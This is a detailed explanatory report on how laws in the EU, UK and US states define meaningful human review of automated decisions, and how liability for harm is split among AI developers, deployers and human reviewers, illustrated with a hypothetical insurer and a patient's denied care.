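The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains the best-known exemption. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, but it must then provide safeguards, such as the chance to have a human intervene. The limits are tighter for decisions that use health data. An insurer can avoid these restrictions by involving a doctor, as long as the decision is then no longer based "solely" on automated processing.

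Guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 say that a token gesture doesn't count as human review. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. This rules out the literal reading, under which one click by one employee would be enough. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal similarly held that Uber had not shown that humans played more than a symbolic part in its decisions to cut off several drivers. The doctor who took 50 seconds has the authority and presumably the competence, but ignored the physiotherapist's notes, so the insurer would probably lose its exemption if someone discovered this.

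In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice also made the exemption harder to use. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman who couldn't get a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, and it replied, in effect, that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the court had ruled the other way, the woman could have demanded an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

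The same reasoning could apply to the hip patient's case. If the developer runs the system and sends the insurer predictions that the insurer's doctors nearly always follow, the prediction may already be the automated decision, and a doctor's later approval would not change that. A long run of 50-second approvals would be good evidence that the doctors rely on the predictions in this way. A high rate of agreement alone would be weaker evidence, because careful doctors will also nearly always agree with an AI that is nearly always right.

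In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to recast Article 22 as a list of situations in which companies may decide by machine alone, and to make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The redraft kept the word "solely". The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which turns the European guidelines' main idea into statute. The 50-second doctor's review would be harder to defend under the British wording, because the argument would start from what the doctor did rather than whether a doctor was involved.

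### California's three conditions

California's privacy regulations spell out what the reviewer has to do. According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* (2025), they cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which happens when a company uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Involvement requires a reviewer who

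- knows how to interpret the output and use it in the decision,
- reviews and analyses the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision, and
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the strength of that analysis.

A company that decides about someone's loan, housing, education, work or health care without such a reviewer must assess the privacy risks beforehand, notify the person, let them opt out, and explain on request how the system works and what it concluded. Companies have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A company with a qualifying reviewer is exempt from these duties, except that it must still assess the privacy risks if it handles sensitive personal information, such as medical records.

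Both sides criticised this definition while the California Privacy Protection Agency was drafting it, and the agency's *FSOR Appendix B* records its answers. An earlier draft had also covered technology that substantially "facilitated" human decisions. Critics warned that, without that word, minimal human involvement would exempt a system from the rules, and some said that businesses had already avoided New York City's law on hiring algorithms this way. They wanted the regulation to state that reviewers need enough time and resources. The agency declined to add this because, it said, analysing an output already includes devoting the necessary time to it.

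Some businesses, by contrast, wanted to replace "relevant" with "necessary" information and let reviewers analyse outputs when appropriate instead of examining each one. The agency refused, although it conceded that a reviewer need not go through "all" information. It also insisted that a company cannot exempt itself from the rules simply by self-certifying.

The 50-second doctor meets the first and third conditions but fails the second, because the physiotherapist's notes were relevant and the doctor didn't look at them. If the whole file had been one page long, 50 seconds might have been enough. A patient's lawyers could cite the agency's remark about necessary time, but that remark is in the commentary, not the regulation, and a company would dispute how much time was necessary.

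A patient may never learn that there is a claim to challenge, because the exemption removes the notice and the right to an explanation, her two most likely ways of finding out that an AI system was involved. A company that wrongly believes its reviewers qualify, or pretends to believe it, sends her no notice, even though she has the strongest reason to challenge the claim. The regulator would have done better to require the notice in every case and let human involvement lift only the other duties.

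The agency justifies the exemption by calling automated decisions without human involvement a "higher-risk use". The AI did well alone in the trials of diagnosis, so it is doubtful that such decisions carry a higher risk of error. But the agency is concerned with privacy, and a patient may reasonably want a person to look at her file even if the person is no more accurate. The hip patient probably gets neither benefit. Faegre Drinker notes that the regulations apply to insurers only for personal information that the state's Insurance Code does not already govern, and a coverage decision is likely to fall under the Code.

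### Colorado's middle category

Colorado's privacy rules divide automated processing into solely automated, human reviewed and human involved. Processing counts as human involved if a person gives meaningful consideration to the data or the output and has the authority to change or influence the outcome. If a person looks at the output without that consideration, as the 50-second doctor does, the processing is only human reviewed.

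Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that people in Colorado may opt out of profiling that feeds into decisions on matters such as lending, insurance and health care. The company must honour the request if the processing is classed as "solely automated" or "human reviewed". It may refuse if the processing is classed as "human involved", provided that it gives the person certain information about the decision.

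Human review therefore earns the company no more than full automation would. The category is still useful because it stops a company from passing off any glance at a screen as involvement. The 50-second doctor belongs in it, and the insurer would have to let the hip patient opt out. But the definition of involvement mentions the data or the output, so a doctor who thought hard about the four-day prediction but never opened the notes might count as involved. California requires the reviewer to look at both the data and the output.

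Colorado's newer law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court delays it. When the governor signed it in May 2026, the AI company x.AI was already challenging the statute that SB 26-189 replaced. The new law gives people a right to human review after a bad result. It covers systems that "materially influence" decisions about employment, lending, insurance, health care and similar matters. A system can materially influence a decision even if a person makes it, so having a doctor make the final decision to refuse coverage does not exempt an insurer. The law excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer.

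After an adverse outcome, the person can request meaningful human review. The law's conditions for it are the most detailed of any in this group. The reviewer must

- have authority to approve, change or override the decision,
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available,
- have training for the task,
- avoid simply deferring to the output, and
- have enough information to understand what the system is for, what it takes in, where it fails and which factors mainly produced the output.

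The doctor's original 50 seconds hardly matter under this law, because the patient can ask for a second review. If the second doctor also spends only 50 seconds and reads only a summary, the review fails because the doctor didn't examine the primary evidence, and very likely also because the doctor deferred to the AI. Deference is much harder to prove, because the record looks the same whether or not a reviewer thought before agreeing. A company worried about appearing deferential might also encourage its doctors to disagree more, and the kidney trial showed that needless disagreement can do harm.

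Another weakness is that the refusal can take effect while someone in the hip patient's position waits for a review, which might take weeks. The company also owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an insurer that issues a hundred thousand refusals a year will probably read that phrase narrowly. Even this limited right may not apply to her. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, note that the law treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's existing rules on algorithmic discrimination, and broadly exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except in their role as employers.

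### Software whose advice a clinician can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device, which means developers must meet its safety requirements. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that advises health professionals if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record, and its purpose must be to support or advise a professional. The fourth condition, which concerns supervision, is that the software must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

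This exemption depends on the product, whereas California's depends on the reviewer. The insurer's system decides about payment and would not normally be a medical device, but a doctor at the nursing facility might use similar software to plan when the hip patient should go home. If the screen shows the records behind the four-day prediction and the reasons for it, the developer can keep the exemption. It makes no difference whether the doctor reads any of this in 50 seconds or five minutes. In its 2022 guidance, however, the FDA kept software for time-critical decisions outside the exemption, reasoning that urgency leaves clinicians too little opportunity to consider other information.

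This design makes some sense because the developer, who receives the benefit, controls what the screen shows but not how many patients the doctor must see that afternoon. Its weak point is the assumption that a professional who can check the reasoning will do so. Language models make the condition harder to meet, because they can write a fluent justification that does not describe how they reached their answer. A doctor who checks that justification against the record may find nothing wrong and still not have reviewed the basis for the recommendation.

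### The EU AI Act requires oversight and gives no exemption for it

Under the EU's AI Act, the law's general framework for AI, supervision is an obligation. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include those used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 14 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to

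- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse it in any particular case, and
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with an exception for some police and border uses. This is the article's only requirement for a human in the loop in the strict sense. A person monitoring the system, or "on the loop", can satisfy the rest.

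Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this division of duties does not match the causes of automation bias. The Act mentions automation bias only in the developer's duties, but workload, fatigue and the working environment also cause it, and the deployer controls those. Laux and Ruschemeier also see a risk that developers will treat a warning in the manual as enough to meet their duty, or will design systems that push reviewers to override too much.

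The developer may have complied fully with Article 14, since the doctor who spent 50 seconds on each file could have overridden the prediction and knew about automation bias. The insurer's position under Article 26 depends on who chose the 50 seconds. If the insurer set a quota that left only that long for each file, it arguably failed to provide the "necessary support" the article requires. If the doctor had ten minutes and used 50 seconds, the insurer can say that it supplied everything the article lists. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention, which might at least reveal the doctor's speed.

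None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies twice missed their deadline for the technical standards meant to turn the Act's general language into detailed requirements. They published the first, on quality management, in October 2026. The Act presumes that a system that meets the standards also meets the corresponding requirements, so whoever drafts the standard on human oversight will have much influence over what oversight means.

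Developers can still avoid the high-risk category through Article 6(3). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that they cannot do so just by adding a requirement for human involvement. In one of its examples, recruiters can override every ranking, but the system remains high-risk because its rankings are the main input to their decisions. Adding a reviewer who cannot override the output would therefore not qualify the system for an exemption either. The guidelines are still a draft, and Commission officials acknowledge that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

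An AI system can earn an exemption if its role is minor. It may perform a narrow procedural task, prepare for an assessment that a person will make, improve the result of work that a person has finished, or detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions. Sorting files into folders can qualify. Marking a document "useful" or "less useful" generally doesn't, because the label influences the person who reads it. A system that recommends an outcome in a specific case is never merely preparatory. A system that profiles people, which includes predicting their health, can't qualify either. If a public health insurer in the EU used the hip patient's four-day prediction to decide whether she was entitled to care, the system would not be exempt, however long the doctor spent on the file, because it would be both recommending an outcome in her case and profiling her.

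The exemption for detecting departures from earlier decisions rewards a particular order of work, in which people reach their own answer before the AI gives its own. In the European Commission's example, officials finish checking who is eligible for a benefit, and the AI then compares their results with past decisions and flags any that differ. A person must carry out a "meaningful and comprehensive" review before any result changes. The doctors in the kidney trial also answered first, and wrong suggestions rarely misled them. The doctor who has 50 seconds to disagree with the AI, by contrast, starts from its prediction.

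Developers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the EU exemption. They must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The authorities can reclassify the system, and can fine the developer if it was trying to avoid the rules. This is better than California's exemption, which a company can claim without telling anyone, because registration at least lets people outside the company know which systems to check.

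### Four approaches in American bills

State legislatures have produced many more definitions. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, sorts recent American bills by how much they require of the human. Most of the bills impose duties without offering a reward, but any of their definitions could serve as the condition for one.

| Approach | Example from Khan's survey | The 50-second doctor |
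|---|---|---|
| Simple review | A 2025 Virginia law prevents AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without human involvement | Passes |
| Right to override | The federal Right to Override Act, a 2025 bill, would let health workers overrule clinical software in the patient's interest | Passes, without ever having to use the right |
| Independent evidence | A 2026 California bill, SB 947, would require employers' reviewers to compile their own evidence about a worker | Fails |
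| Reserved tasks | A 2025 Texas law prohibits the use of algorithms to deny health benefits | Cannot pass, because no review makes the AI's refusal lawful |

Simple review is the weakest approach, and it is also the one that earns outright rewards. Under some of these bills, a business need not disclose that it used AI on a document, such as a healthcare document, if a person has reviewed it. Khan warns that even a cursory review can then let a business avoid disclosure. The review could be even quicker than the doctor's 50 seconds, since a clerk could do it in ten.

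A right to override the AI protects reviewers who already want to disagree with it, but not those who don't notice a reason to. Even reviewers who want to disagree may find the right hard to use if their employer counts how many files each doctor clears. An earlier version of California's SB 1011, a bill on critical infrastructure, addressed this by prohibiting performance targets and system designs that might pressure workers into accepting the AI's recommendation. The later version gives workers "unimpeded authority" to override but omits that prohibition, which would have helped the hip patient's doctor more than the authority to override.

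Requiring independent evidence directly addresses the 50-second problem, because a doctor can't assemble a case from the physiotherapist's notes without opening them. A Washington bill would similarly stop schools from punishing a student based on a predicted score unless someone investigates independently. The drawback is that the doctor still has to build each case from the beginning. The requirement makes most sense for rare, serious decisions, such as dismissals, and least for routine approvals.

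A law that reserves tasks for people doesn't have to define review, but it also prevents the use of AI that could do those tasks better. An Illinois bill lists the nursing tasks that AI may not perform, including assessments, care plans and decisions on discharge. The ban would apply even if an AI system judged more accurately than nurses when patients can safely go home. Khan describes such bills as protecting workers' jobs and their right to do the essential parts of their work, and those are better reasons for a ban than accuracy is.

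Even the demanding definitions only describe a procedure. The overconfident doctor from the earlier example, whose review did more harm than good, might read every page, write up independent evidence and never defer to the AI. That would satisfy California's conditions, Colorado's conditions and the independent-evidence bills. The 50-second doctor fails most of these requirements but does less damage because that doctor changes almost nothing.

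*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes the same difficulty for the AI Act. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the reviewer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Both doctors would pass. The auditor could instead test by experiment whether reviewers detect and correct bad outputs, but this costs far more and the results may not apply to reviewers in another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with the checklist and testing where its results are unclear. The Act gives regulators some support for going beyond a checklist, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this word loses its meaning if nobody assesses whether the measures work.

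## Who pays for harm today when a human was supervising

Meeting one of these definitions can free a company from regulatory duties, but ordinary liability law still determines who pays when a supervised decision injures someone. Any protection a regulator offers would change that result. In most places, having a reviewer adds another party whom the injured person can sue and the other defendants can blame.

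Who employs the reviewer largely determines which defendant benefits. If the hip patient's insurer employs the doctor who approved the refusal, the insurer generally has to pay for the doctor's carelessness as well as its own, under a rule called vicarious liability. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pennsylvania case in which the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total put the employer over the 60% threshold at which Pennsylvania can make one defendant pay the whole award.

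So an insurer gains little by blaming its own doctor. But blaming the doctor can save the developer a lot, because it doesn't employ the doctor and may not have to pay for the doctor's share of the fault. An insurer that hired an outside firm to do its reviews could also try blaming the firm, since companies are less often liable for the mistakes of independent contractors than for those of employees.

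### Europe: the developer pays even if the doctor should have noticed

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, takes most of that advantage away from developers. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and earlier ones stay under the older rules. It counts software as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable if a defect causes death, injury, damage to property or the loss of private data. The hip patient could claim for her second fracture and the resulting costs, but not for the refusal itself. Someone who wrongly lost a job offer or a loan could not use the directive.

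Under Article 13, a court may not reduce the developer's liability because someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. Suppose the four-day prediction was defective, and the doctor would have noticed if they had opened the physiotherapist's notes. The developer still owes the patient the full amount. National law may let the developer recover part of the money from the insurer or the doctor afterwards, but the patient doesn't have to wait for that dispute to end. A court can reduce the award only if the patient herself was at fault.

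A developer could still argue that the system wasn't defective, because its instructions told the insurer to have a doctor check every prediction. Courts must take the instructions into account, but they must also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. A developer can easily foresee that a doctor may check predictions in a hurry. The developer would have a better defence if the doctor had ignored the prediction and refused the care for other reasons, since the defect would then not have caused the harm.

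The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. If the patient presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant records. The court will presume a defect if

- the developer fails to hand them over,
- the system broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

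Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused any harm typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, she only has to show that it is likely. The developer can rebut all of these presumptions, and none of them depends on whether a doctor reviewed the case. Supervision could still matter under the safety rules. Once the AI Act's oversight duties apply, a court might presume that a high-risk system is defective if people cannot effectively oversee it.

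The directive doesn't cover the doctor or an insurer that only uses a system it bought. Claims against them depend on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. It might not have helped the hip patient much, because, as Wilson and colleagues noted, it excluded systems in which a human played a role. EU law therefore gives her presumptions against the system's developer but not against the insurer that gave the doctor 50 seconds.

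### Three American states

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* traces the idea to cases such as Air Canada's. The airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible.

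AB 316 does not create strict liability. The injured person must still prove her case, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. This probably makes a human reviewer, such as a doctor, more useful to the developer than before, because the developer can still blame the reviewer after losing the option of blaming the machine. A deployer can also use supervision to show that it took reasonable care, and Baker Botts lists evidence of human oversight among the records a company may need.

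Colorado's SB 26-189 divides responsibility for unlawful discrimination between developers and deployers by relative fault. Suppose an employer's screening software illegally rejects older applicants, and one of them wins $100,000. If the developer is 40% at fault, it owes $40,000 and the employer owes $60,000. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* explains that the law rules out joint and several liability, which would have let the applicant collect the whole award from either company. If the developer is bankrupt, the applicant loses the $40,000.

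The developer isn't liable if the employer used the software in a way the developer did not intend. Developers must give deployers instructions for appropriate use, including human review where it applies. A developer could therefore write that a recruiter must examine every rejection, and later argue that an employer who skipped this step had misused the software. Developers can easily write such an instruction even when it is unrealistic.

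Colorado also restricts indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. Goodwin describes a general ban on them, while Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes a narrower rule that voids clauses protecting a party from liability for its own discriminatory use of the technology. On either reading, an employer can't use a contract to make the developer pay for the employer's own discrimination. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override the whole Colorado law.

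A 2026 Connecticut law bars employers from using the fact that they relied on automated decision technology as a defense against a discrimination claim. But courts may treat proactive testing for bias as a mitigating factor, according to Arnold & Porter. Of these laws, Connecticut's comes closest to rewarding measured performance, because an employer can benefit from the tests whether or not a recruiter reviewed the decisions.

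| Law | Developer | Deployer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Owes the injured person the full amount despite the reviewer's mistake | Outside the directive unless it built or substantially modified the system | Outside the directive; national law applies |
| California's AB 316 | Can blame the reviewer but not the AI's autonomy | Can cite supervision as evidence of care | Can't blame the AI's autonomy either |
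| Colorado's SB 26-189 | May avoid liability if the deployer skipped a review the instructions required | Remains responsible for decisions the AI influenced, reviewed or not | Gets no separate share in the split between developer and deployer |
| Connecticut's 2026 law | Not the target of the rule on defences | Gains from testing for bias, not from the reviewer's presence | No special protection |

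### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the person blamed similarly protects the technology and the company behind it. The 50-second doctor could easily end up in this position. The insurer set the pace and the developer designed a screen that showed one paragraph, but the doctor's name is on the refusal. A patient's lawyer can prove in minutes that the doctor approved the refusal, but proving that the screen was badly designed may take years and require experts.

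Because of vicarious liability, an employed doctor often does not pay the damages personally, but may still face disciplinary proceedings, a damaged reputation or dismissal.

Tschider is more concerned with the injured person. She argues that companies may put a human in the loop because the system needs one or because a human can reduce the risk, but also because a human can absorb liability. Companies shift liability partly by giving the human duties in a contract or manual. If the human fails at one of them, the company uses that failure to deny responsibility. If the human cannot pay, the injured person bears the loss.

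Her main example is Tesla, whose manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act at all times, even when the "Full Self-Driving" feature is on. In 2024, Tschider found that Tesla had defeated most lawsuits by arguing that the driver should have corrected the car, and she did not expect the remaining ones to succeed. In August 2025, however, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash, and the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone, two-thirds responsible. The victims were bystanders who had never agreed to Tesla's terms. The hip patient hasn't signed a contract with the developer either, so the developer's protection from liability is weaker against her than against the insurer.

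Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries, rejecting Google's similar argument that users can check the information for themselves. If courts took the same view of professional reviewers, a developer couldn't avoid liability by showing that a doctor had been able to check the prediction. But a doctor, unlike an ordinary user of a search engine, is paid to check.

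### The case for holding professionals responsible

The American case *Mata v. Avianca* shows why blaming the nearest human is sometimes right. Two lawyers submitted a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending the citations after others questioned them. The judge found that they had abandoned their role as gatekeepers. Anyone with access to a legal database could have found the problem in minutes, and the court and the clients were relying on the lawyers to check.

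That ruling concerned sanctions, but Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would apply similar reasoning to claims for damages. When a professional acts on an AI system's advice, Yao would have courts use the existing law of professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation. In malpractice cases, courts compare the professional's conduct with what a competent member of the profession would have done, so a doctor can't defend a bad decision merely by saying that the AI recommended it.

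Professionals are also easier to sue than software companies in some respects. American courts have long recognised that a doctor owes a duty to a patient, but still disagree about whether software is a product. The duty is clearer for the doctor who treats the hip patient than for the insurer's doctor, who never meets her. If the law excused every professional who followed an AI, a patient injured by a careless approval might find nobody liable.

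The case for blaming the reviewer depends on what the reviewer could have done. The lawyers in *Mata* had the time, skill and means to check. The hip patient's doctor lacked the time if the insurer set the 50-second pace, but a court that saw only the doctor's approval would not know that. The doctor therefore needs records of how much time the insurer allowed as much as the patient does.

### How jurors divide the blame

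Nguyen and colleagues published an experiment in November 2026 on how people assign blame when an AI system is involved. They gave each of 199 American mock jurors two of four invented cases. In one, an editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaked it. In another, an AI system deleted a business's data after the victim had ignored advice to make backups. None of the cases included a formal reviewer, and the nearest equivalent was the user who had given the AI its task.

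Participants first divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company behind the AI and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI isn't a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again among the other three.

Three participants started with the same answer in the manuscript case and reacted differently.

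| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Divided it in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Moved blame to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the victim had lost $100,000 and the law simply deducted her share of the fault, the last juror would have cut her compensation from $90,000 to $75,000 on learning a legal rule that had nothing to do with her conduct.

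In 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user took on some of the AI's share of the blame that could have gone to the company. But this figure includes jurors who divided the share in proportion, as American courts commonly do when one wrongdoer cannot pay. In 27% of answers, the victim or the user took on more than a proportional division would have given them. The 27% figure is better evidence that a company can benefit when people blame its AI, but it leaves out answers in which blame moved the other way, so it does not show that jurors favoured companies on average. The experiment did not test whether a human reviewer would have taken on some of the AI's share instead.

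The researchers also tested whether jurors change their findings to avoid a legal cliff. In some states, a victim who is 50% or more at fault receives nothing, so a hip patient with a $100,000 loss would receive $51,000 if found 49% at fault and nothing if found 50% at fault. Other states bar recovery if the victim is at fault at all. Defendants can face cliffs too, such as a rule that a defendant who is at least 51% at fault may have to pay the whole award.

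In the last stage, some jurors learned about one of four such rules, and the rest learned only about rules without a cliff. All of them could see on a calculator how their percentages would change the payments. Few crossed a threshold, with 10 of 258 answers doing so among jurors who knew about a cliff and 3 of 131 among the others. Nine of the ten moves helped the victim. None of the four rules had a clear effect on its own, but together they made an outcome favourable to the victim about 4 percentage points more likely.

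Jurors who crossed a threshold did not mention the money. One lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and repeated the earlier explanation almost word for word. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51% after assuming, without basis in the case, that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe. Real juries deliberate together, and many participants started too far from a threshold for a small change to matter, so the experiment can't rule out a larger effect in close cases.

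Nguyen and colleagues conclude that states should apply joint and several liability to anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. A victim could then collect the full award from a company even if the jury moved part of the company's blame to a user with no money. The rule would not help where jurors moved the blame to the victim, as they did in about a quarter of the answers that had blamed the AI.

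Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a case in which a treatment harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and a doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, the doctor got no comparable protection from rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

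Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had detected the problem. Telling them how often the AI raised false alarms weakened this effect. A reviewer who disagrees with an AI therefore creates evidence that a patient's lawyer can use, especially if the AI was right. The AI's false-alarm rate may matter as much to the reviewer's defence as anything in the patient's file.

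### Proposals in Congress

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt existing American law covers AI agents that act against their instructions. Members of both parties have proposed to fill this gap, mostly by making it easier to sue developers.

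The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems nationwide. Claimants could sue the developer on grounds including defective design or a missing warning. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that deployers could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without permission, but could ask the court to dismiss the claim against them if the developer is available and solvent. The hip patient's insurer might then be dismissed from the case even though it set the doctor's pace, unless the patient could show that rushed review was misuse. Two more senators became sponsors in March 2026, but the legislation tracker PolicyRisk lists no votes on the bill.

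Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act is at an earlier stage: she released it as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents cause harm. A narrower bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking under both civil and criminal law, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

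A model bill that the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, drafted for legislators deals more directly with the problem Tschider describes. It would void any contract between businesses that passes a frontier developer's liability on to others. Courts would also consider a model's human control mechanisms when deciding whether the model is defective. The bill would therefore treat human control as something the developer has to build in, rather than as a reason to blame the user.

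Two broader drafts would create a duty of care for AI companies. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would impose one on developers and deployers, but Manatt, in *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, considered it unlikely to advance in its original form. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were negotiating the other draft in September 2026, and that it would also override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Depending on the final wording, it could displace the new rules in California, Colorado and Connecticut. The RISE Act, by contrast, would protect developers when a professional uses their product.

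## How liability changes the effort of supervisors and developers

Liability law determines who pays for a mistake. It also affects how many mistakes happen, because a company that expects to pay has a reason to take care. Immunity weakens that reason, so a legislature that offers immunity in return for supervision is assuming that the supervision will prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits did.

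### A hypothetical insurer with three options

Suppose the hip patient's insurer uses AI to decide 100,000 claims a year. The AI gets 4% of them wrong, and each error costs a patient $5,000. Most patients never sue, and some lawsuits fail, so patients as a group recover only 5% of their losses in court. The figures in this example are hypothetical.

The insurer could send out the AI's decisions without review. It could pay for nominal review, which takes 50 seconds, costs $0.50 a claim and catches 10% of the errors. Or it could pay for careful review, which takes 10 minutes, costs $6 and catches 60%. For simplicity, assume that reviewers never change a correct decision to a wrong one.

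Without review, the AI's 4,000 errors cost patients $20 million, and the insurer pays 5% of that, or $1 million. Careful review costs the insurer $600,000 and leaves 1,600 errors, which cost patients $8 million. The insurer pays 5% of that, or $400,000, so it spends $1 million in total with or without review.

| | No review | Nominal review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviewers | $0 | $0.05m | $0.6m |
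| Errors left | 4,000 | 3,600 | 1,600 |
| Harm to patients | $20m | $18m | $8m |
| **Total cost to society** | $20m | $18.05m | $8.6m |
| **Insurer's cost** under ordinary liability | $1.0m | $0.95m | $1.0m |
| **Insurer's cost** with immunity for any review | $1.0m | $0.05m | $0.6m |
| **Insurer's cost** with immunity only for verified careful review | $1.0m | $0.95m | $0.6m |

The total loss to society is the cost of the reviewers plus the harm to patients. It leaves out compensation, which moves money from the insurer to patients without changing the total.

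Careful review would prevent $10 million more harm than nominal review and cost the insurer $550,000 more in reviewers. Under ordinary liability, the insurer would save only 5% of that $10 million, or $500,000. It therefore saves $50,000 by choosing nominal review, and society loses a net $9.45 million.

Immunity for any review makes nominal review almost free. The insurer had already chosen nominal review, so its reviewers do what they did before, and patients suffer the same $18 million of harm. The only change is that patients lose the $900,000 they used to recover. The result is worse if the insurer had been reviewing carefully, because it can now save money by switching to nominal review, which adds $10 million of harm.

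If the legislature grants immunity only for careful review, and someone verifies that the review was careful, careful review becomes the insurer's cheapest option. It corrects 2,000 more errors than nominal review would. The 1,600 patients whose errors remain recover nothing, although under ordinary liability they would have recovered $400,000 in total. If one in 20 of them would have recovered the full $5,000, 80 people lose that sum so that 2,000 others get the right decision. Patients as a group are still better off, because the harm they bear after compensation falls from $17.1 million to $8 million.

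This insurer also needs less than full immunity to make careful review worthwhile. If the law cut its damages by a quarter in return for careful review, its cost would fall to $900,000, which is less than it would pay with nominal review. The patients would still receive $300,000 of their $400,000.

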